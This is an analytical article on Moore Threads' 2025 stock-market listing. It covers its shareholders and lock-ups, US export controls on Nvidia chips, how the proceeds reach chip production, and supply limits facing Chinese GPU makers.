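On 24 November Moore Threads announced a share buyback that might steady the price. It said it would spend between 500 million and 1 billion yuan over the next year, paying at most 511 yuan a share. At the 4 December price, 1 billion yuan would buy only about 3.7 million shares, or 2% of the number due for release. The company intends to give the shares to staff, so the buyback won't permanently reduce the number in issue. Unless the company borrows the money, the buyback would also use up to a fifth of the cash it had at the end of September.

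On the evening of 6 December the company announced its largest delivery so far, 20,000 S5000 products for a single AI cluster that was now running. It cautioned that future orders were uncertain.

Nearly half the company will remain under lock-up after the release. Investors who bought roughly 80 million shares shortly before the listing must hold them for three years from purchase, which for most means until late 2027 or early 2028. Zhang Jianzhong and the partnerships he controls can't sell their 30.94% until December 2028 at the earliest. Zhang has promised not to sell below the offer price for two years after his lock-up ends.

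## What the listing showed about Chinese capital for AI chips

Many people read the first-day surge as proof that Chinese investors will pay to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. In *Moore Threads soars 468% in debut as China accelerates its GPU push*, Xu explained the price as a bet on policy support and growing demand for AI computing, and quoted a strategist who called the listing a milestone for the whole industry. Treating the surge as proof assumes that buyers were betting on Chinese chips replacing foreign ones, that the money was private, that it reached companies developing chips, and that those companies can turn it into chips worth buying.

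### The bet on replacing Nvidia

The United States and China had both restricted Nvidia's sales in China by the time Moore Threads listed. Washington has required export licences for advanced AI chips since 2022. *大跌20%，国产算力被错杀了* (董, 2026) describes how Chinese internet companies lost access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 and turned to the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, until Washington banned that too in April 2025. Washington allowed H20 sales again that summer, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

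On 8 December 2025, three days after the listing, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The rule allowing case-by-case licences followed in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). If investors valued Moore Threads mainly because Nvidia was absent, the announcement should have hurt the shares, but they rose 57% from their first-day close to their peak on 11 December. Buyers may have ignored the news, or they may have expected Beijing to keep the H200 out. In *How Chinese Chipmakers Are Igniting a New IPO Supercycle*, Liimatainen (2025) wrote in December that China's position was still unclear.

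Beijing did largely resist H200 imports. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China began letting in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

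Chinese chips replaced many of Nvidia's. Yicai's *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments in China fell 21 percentage points from 2025, to 34% in the first half of 2026. But buyers mostly turned to other AI accelerators, which are designed more narrowly for AI work than GPUs are. Shipments of these accelerators rose nearly 80% to just over a million, while GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000.

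Based on these figures, GPU makers other than Nvidia shipped roughly 308,000 GPUs in the first half of 2026, assuming all of Nvidia's shipments were GPUs. They shipped about 290,000 in the first half of 2025, if Nvidia's share in that half matched its share for the full year. By this estimate, Nvidia's GPU rivals as a group hardly grew, and almost all the chips that replaced Nvidia's were of other kinds. Moore Threads did much better than the group, but an investor who correctly predicted Nvidia's decline could still have picked the wrong kind of company.

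Buyers also didn't need a view on Nvidia to want the shares at the offer price. An investor quoted by Tencent Technology said institutions take share allotments to make quick money and sell when they can, whatever the company's results. When the institutions' nine-month lock-up ended on 7 September 2026, the day's five largest sellers were all institutional accounts. They sold 1.46 billion yuan of shares, which TMTPost's *摩尔线程解禁即跌停，一场国产GPU的“反厄尔尼诺”现象？* (2026) estimated at 43% of the day's trading. That was only about 14% of the shares released that day, but the price was stuck at its daily lower limit, which may have kept others from selling.

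The quick gain depended on other people paying 600 yuan for a share that had just cost 114. Liimatainen suggests they did so because China's property slump and its limits on investing abroad leave retail investors with few other chances at high returns, and that patriotism may play a part. KrASIA's *Moore Threads makes record IPO debut as China’s AI chip fever rages* adds the hope of finding the next Cambricon. Domestic substitution was probably the main reason these buyers chose a GPU company, but that doesn't mean they intended to finance one for years.

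### Whose money it was

Moore Threads had 86 shareholders before the offering. The register in the listing announcement lists their names, which are enough to sort most of the larger shareholders into groups.

| Holders before the offering | Main names | Share of the company after the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and his partnerships | Zhang Jianzhong, four partnerships | 30.9% |
| State-linked investors | Guosheng Capital, China Mobile, Shenzhen Capital Group, China Merchants | 8.2% |
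| Venture funds | HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), 5Y Capital, GGV | 6.4% |
| Technology companies | Shenzhen H&T, Tencent, Lenovo | 1.9% |
| Insurers | Hexie Health | 1.4% |
| Others | Mostly investment partnerships | 36.2% |

The last group is the largest, and its members' names rarely show whose money they invest, so the state-linked share is a minimum. Official labels understate it further, since the register marks only three holders, with 1.6% between them, as state-owned or state-controlled. It does not mark Guosheng Capital, which has its roots in a Shanghai state holding group, or China Mobile's fund.

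The state was more prominent among the strategic investors, who bought a fifth of the new shares for 1.6 billion yuan. The largest was the China Insurance Investment Fund, which invests insurers' pooled money and paid 500 million. Beijing Electronics Holding's investment arm paid 300 million. Five other state-linked investors, including arms of China Telecom and China South Industries and local funds from Wuxi and Hefei, paid 266 million together. A staff plan bought 333 million yuan of shares for 186 managers and employees, each of whom contributed at least 1 million. CITIC's subsidiary bought the 160 million yuan of shares it was required to take.

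The remaining 41 million yuan came from a Meituan company, the only private technology company in the placement. State-linked investors supplied 35% of the money, or 67% if the insurers' fund is counted among them. Even the higher figure is conservative, because it leaves out CITIC, which also belongs to a state-owned group.

The placement was the smaller part of the offering. Institutions bought another 4.5 billion yuan of shares and retail investors 1.9 billion. Much of the institutions' money belonged to people saving through funds, and the rules did not require the institutions to bid. The state invested alongside private investors at every stage before trading began.

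Foreign banks later appeared among the largest holders of tradable shares. 上海证券报 reported that at the end of September 2026 Morgan Stanley held 794,500 shares, UBS 521,200, Goldman Sachs 480,900 and J.P. Morgan 479,600. Together they had about 4% of the free float, or 0.5% of the company. Banks often hold shares to cover contracts they have sold to clients, so these holdings are weak evidence of the banks' own opinion of the company. Index funds, which buy whatever their index contains, were also prominent, and one that tracks the STAR 50 index nearly doubled its holding during the quarter.

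On 6 December 2026, the day before almost 40% of Moore Threads' shares were due to come out of lock-up, several state-linked holders promised support. National Business Daily's *摩尔线程近四成股份明日解禁，多家国资及产业资本股东表态继续持有* (2026) named seven holders. China Mobile's fund said it had no plans to sell for now, and others said they would keep their shares but that any future sales would be orderly. Neither statement is a new lock-up. Going by the register, the seven hold about 16 million of the 186 million shares being released, or under 9%, so even if they all keep their word, private holders and other funds will decide what happens to the price.

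State-linked bodies were useful shareholders but not dominant ones. The government probably helped Moore Threads more by keeping 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong than through these shareholdings.

### From the share sale to the chips

Moore Threads planned to spend the proceeds on developing an AI chip for both training and running models, a graphics chip, and an AI system-on-chip (a processor that combines several functions on one piece of silicon), and to use the rest as working capital. All three are research projects, and none includes money for a factory.

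In December 2025, Moore Threads announced that it would put idle proceeds in cash products. It had just asked investors for 8 billion yuan, but chip research takes years, so some of the money would go unused for a while. The company spent 1.34 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the 7 billion yuan assigned to the three projects would last nearly four years, even if the company did no other research. The proceeds are held in supervised accounts at ten banks, under agreements that give CITIC a part in monitoring them.

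Moore Threads owns no chip plant, so investors' money can reach manufacturing only through the company's orders, which used up most of its operating cash in 2026. The accounts don't separate the offering money from other cash, but the offering let the company place larger orders than its sales alone could have supported.

The surge brought Moore Threads no money, but it could have helped the industry by making it easier for other companies to list. "Everyone is racing to secure capital," an executive close to the GPU companies told Xu. All three Shanghai GPU listings did very well on their first day.

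| Company | First trading day | Raised | First-day gain at close | Fall from peak by 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan | 425% | 72% |
| MetaX | 17 December 2025 | About 4 billion yuan | 693% | 68% |
| Enflame | 11 September 2026 | At an offer value of 61.2 billion yuan | 179% | 45% |

MetaX's sum is derived from Liimatainen's combined figure of $1.7 billion for the first two companies. Enflame's offer value is the price of the whole company, not the amount it raised. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong in early 2026. By 25 November, Biren had fallen 82% from its peak and Iluvatar CoreX 86%, according to 财经杂志's *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026).

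Moore Threads' success can't have prompted most of these listings. When Moore Threads began trading, MetaX already had approval, Biren was preparing its Hong Kong listing, and CXMT was well into its review. The success is more likely to have prompted Enflame's listing, since the exchange sent Enflame its first questions two months after the surge.

Even in Enflame's listing, little of the market's enthusiasm turned into money for the company. Enflame sold its shares at 142.18 yuan, and 金融界's *燧原暴涨180%，“三小龙”却跌了，市值较高点回调超5成* (2026) reported a first-day close of 397 yuan, which valued the company at about 171 billion yuan. It was the third Chinese GPU company whose shares traders had bought at several times the offer price, yet it sold them for about a third of that day's closing price.

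Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* reported that CXMT passed the exchange's review in May 2026 with a plan to raise 29.5 billion yuan. That is nearly four times what Moore Threads raised, and CXMT makes its own chips, so the money should reach factories more directly. But CXMT had earned a net profit of 33 billion yuan in the first quarter alone, more than it sought from investors, so its listing is weak evidence of whether investors will finance companies that lose money.

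### Limits that money can't remove

Chinese GPU designers need advanced factories and high-bandwidth memory, and both are scarce. The United States tightened access to factories on 16 November 2026 with a rule covering advanced logic chips, broadly those made with 16- or 14-nanometre or finer processes. According to Yicai, the rule removed two ways for a foundry to show that a Chinese customer's chip was simple enough to make without a licence. The designer could no longer certify the number of transistors itself, and a packaging company could no longer confirm it. Only declarations from designers approved by the US government still count.

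On 25 November, shares in all five listed Chinese GPU designers fell, Moore Threads by 7% and Biren by 25%. They fell even though Nvidia had said a week earlier that it was no longer shipping to China, which should have helped its rivals. Investors were worried about who would make the rivals' chips. There were also reports that TSMC and Samsung had paused some deliveries to Chinese customers, though Yicai could not confirm the rumours about Samsung.

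Moore Threads is less exposed than some chip designers to losing foreign foundries. An investor told 财经杂志 that companies already on the US Entity List, including Moore Threads, Biren and Cambricon, had long since moved their main products to Chinese production lines. Enflame and Iluvatar had kept foreign foundries as an option for their best chips. However, China has little advanced capacity, and another investor told the magazine that it goes first to the leading designers. If companies that lose foreign suppliers turn to the same factories, Moore Threads will have to compete harder for capacity.

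Memory is a similar problem. 董 considers supply the industry's main bottleneck and reports a shortage of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. Cambricon's figures are consistent with a supply bottleneck. It held 8.25 billion yuan of inventory in mid-2026, but only 85 million yuan of that was finished goods, so it was selling chips about as fast as it could complete them. When supply is short, extra capital lets one company order earlier or pay more than another, but it may not increase the total number of chips. New Chinese factories and memory plants could, but they take years to build.

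### Better chips and bigger clusters

Bernstein Research estimated that Moore Threads held about 1% of China's AI accelerator market in 2024, according to KrASIA. The company's Pinghu chip performs 32 trillion standard-precision calculations a second, more than Nvidia's A100 but fewer than the H100. This comparison is of limited use for AI, which mostly relies on lower-precision arithmetic and needs fast memory and fast links between chips. A senior executive at a systems integrator told Xu that Chinese GPUs still trailed in bandwidth and single-card performance, though good system design could make up some of the difference.

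Two weeks after the listing, the company presented its next generation of chips. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nvidia Billionaire Unveils New AI Chips After China IPO Debut* (2025) reported that Zhang hoped developers would "no longer need to wait for advanced foreign products". 金融界's *摩尔线程市值跌破2000亿背后* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company was still promising products on the new Huagang architecture before the end of the year.

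The older S5000 card provides better evidence because customers are buying it in quantity. At one investor's figure of about 100,000 yuan a card, the 20,000-card cluster that Moore Threads announced in December 2026 would be worth roughly 2 billion yuan, more than the company's third-quarter revenue. The customer will use the cluster mainly to train large models, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程：面向大模型训练的2万卡全功能GPU产品已全部交付* (2026). The delivery shows that the company can supply cards on this scale. It will take longer to find out how well 20,000 cards can train a model together over weeks when some of them fail.

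At the same price, JD Cloud's 100,000-card cluster would cost about 10 billion yuan, three times Moore Threads' sales in the first nine months of 2026. The cluster is still a plan, and Moore Threads would need to find the memory and factory capacity to supply it.

Cambricon has gone furthest in turning capital into a business.

| January to September 2026 | Revenue, billion yuan | Net profit, billion yuan |
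|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 9.53 | 3.72 |
| Moore Threads | 3.29 | 0.04 |
| MetaX (company forecast) | 2.54–3.11 | 0.59–0.72 |

These figures, from Yicai, make MetaX look much more profitable than Moore Threads, but 董 points out that MetaX's first-half profit of 612 million yuan included a gain of 887 million on its investments. The company said this gain would not last. Cambricon is the only one of the three with a large profit from selling chips.

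Cambricon listed in 2020 but did not make money from its main business until the last quarter of 2024. Its Siyuan 590 chip was ready in 2023, in time for a single customer that provided 79% of its 2024 revenue. Moore Threads' S4000, launched in December 2023, had less than half the Siyuan 590's computing power at the precision common in AI, and its S5000 was not ready for large deliveries until June 2025. Cambricon's success supports the idea that patient capital can produce a competitive Chinese supplier. It also suggests that having the right chip at the right time mattered more than money, which Cambricon had had for years. 财经杂志 classes Cambricon as a maker of specialised AI chips rather than GPUs, and most of Nvidia's lost sales went to makers of specialised chips.

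The private equity investor who warned Tencent Technology about rising card prices thought the fall in Moore Threads' shares was reasonable, because Chinese cards cost too much for products that at best compete with the H200. One objection is that Chinese companies can't compare prices with a chip they aren't allowed to import. Computing centres may also keep ordering Chinese cards, since the government's plan for the communications industry calls for a large expansion of AI computing by 2030.

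But this makes Chinese sales a poor test of whether Chinese chips are competitive. The H200s stored in Hong Kong amount to about 60% of the GPUs shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If Beijing released them, Moore Threads would have to win orders from customers who could buy Nvidia's chips instead.
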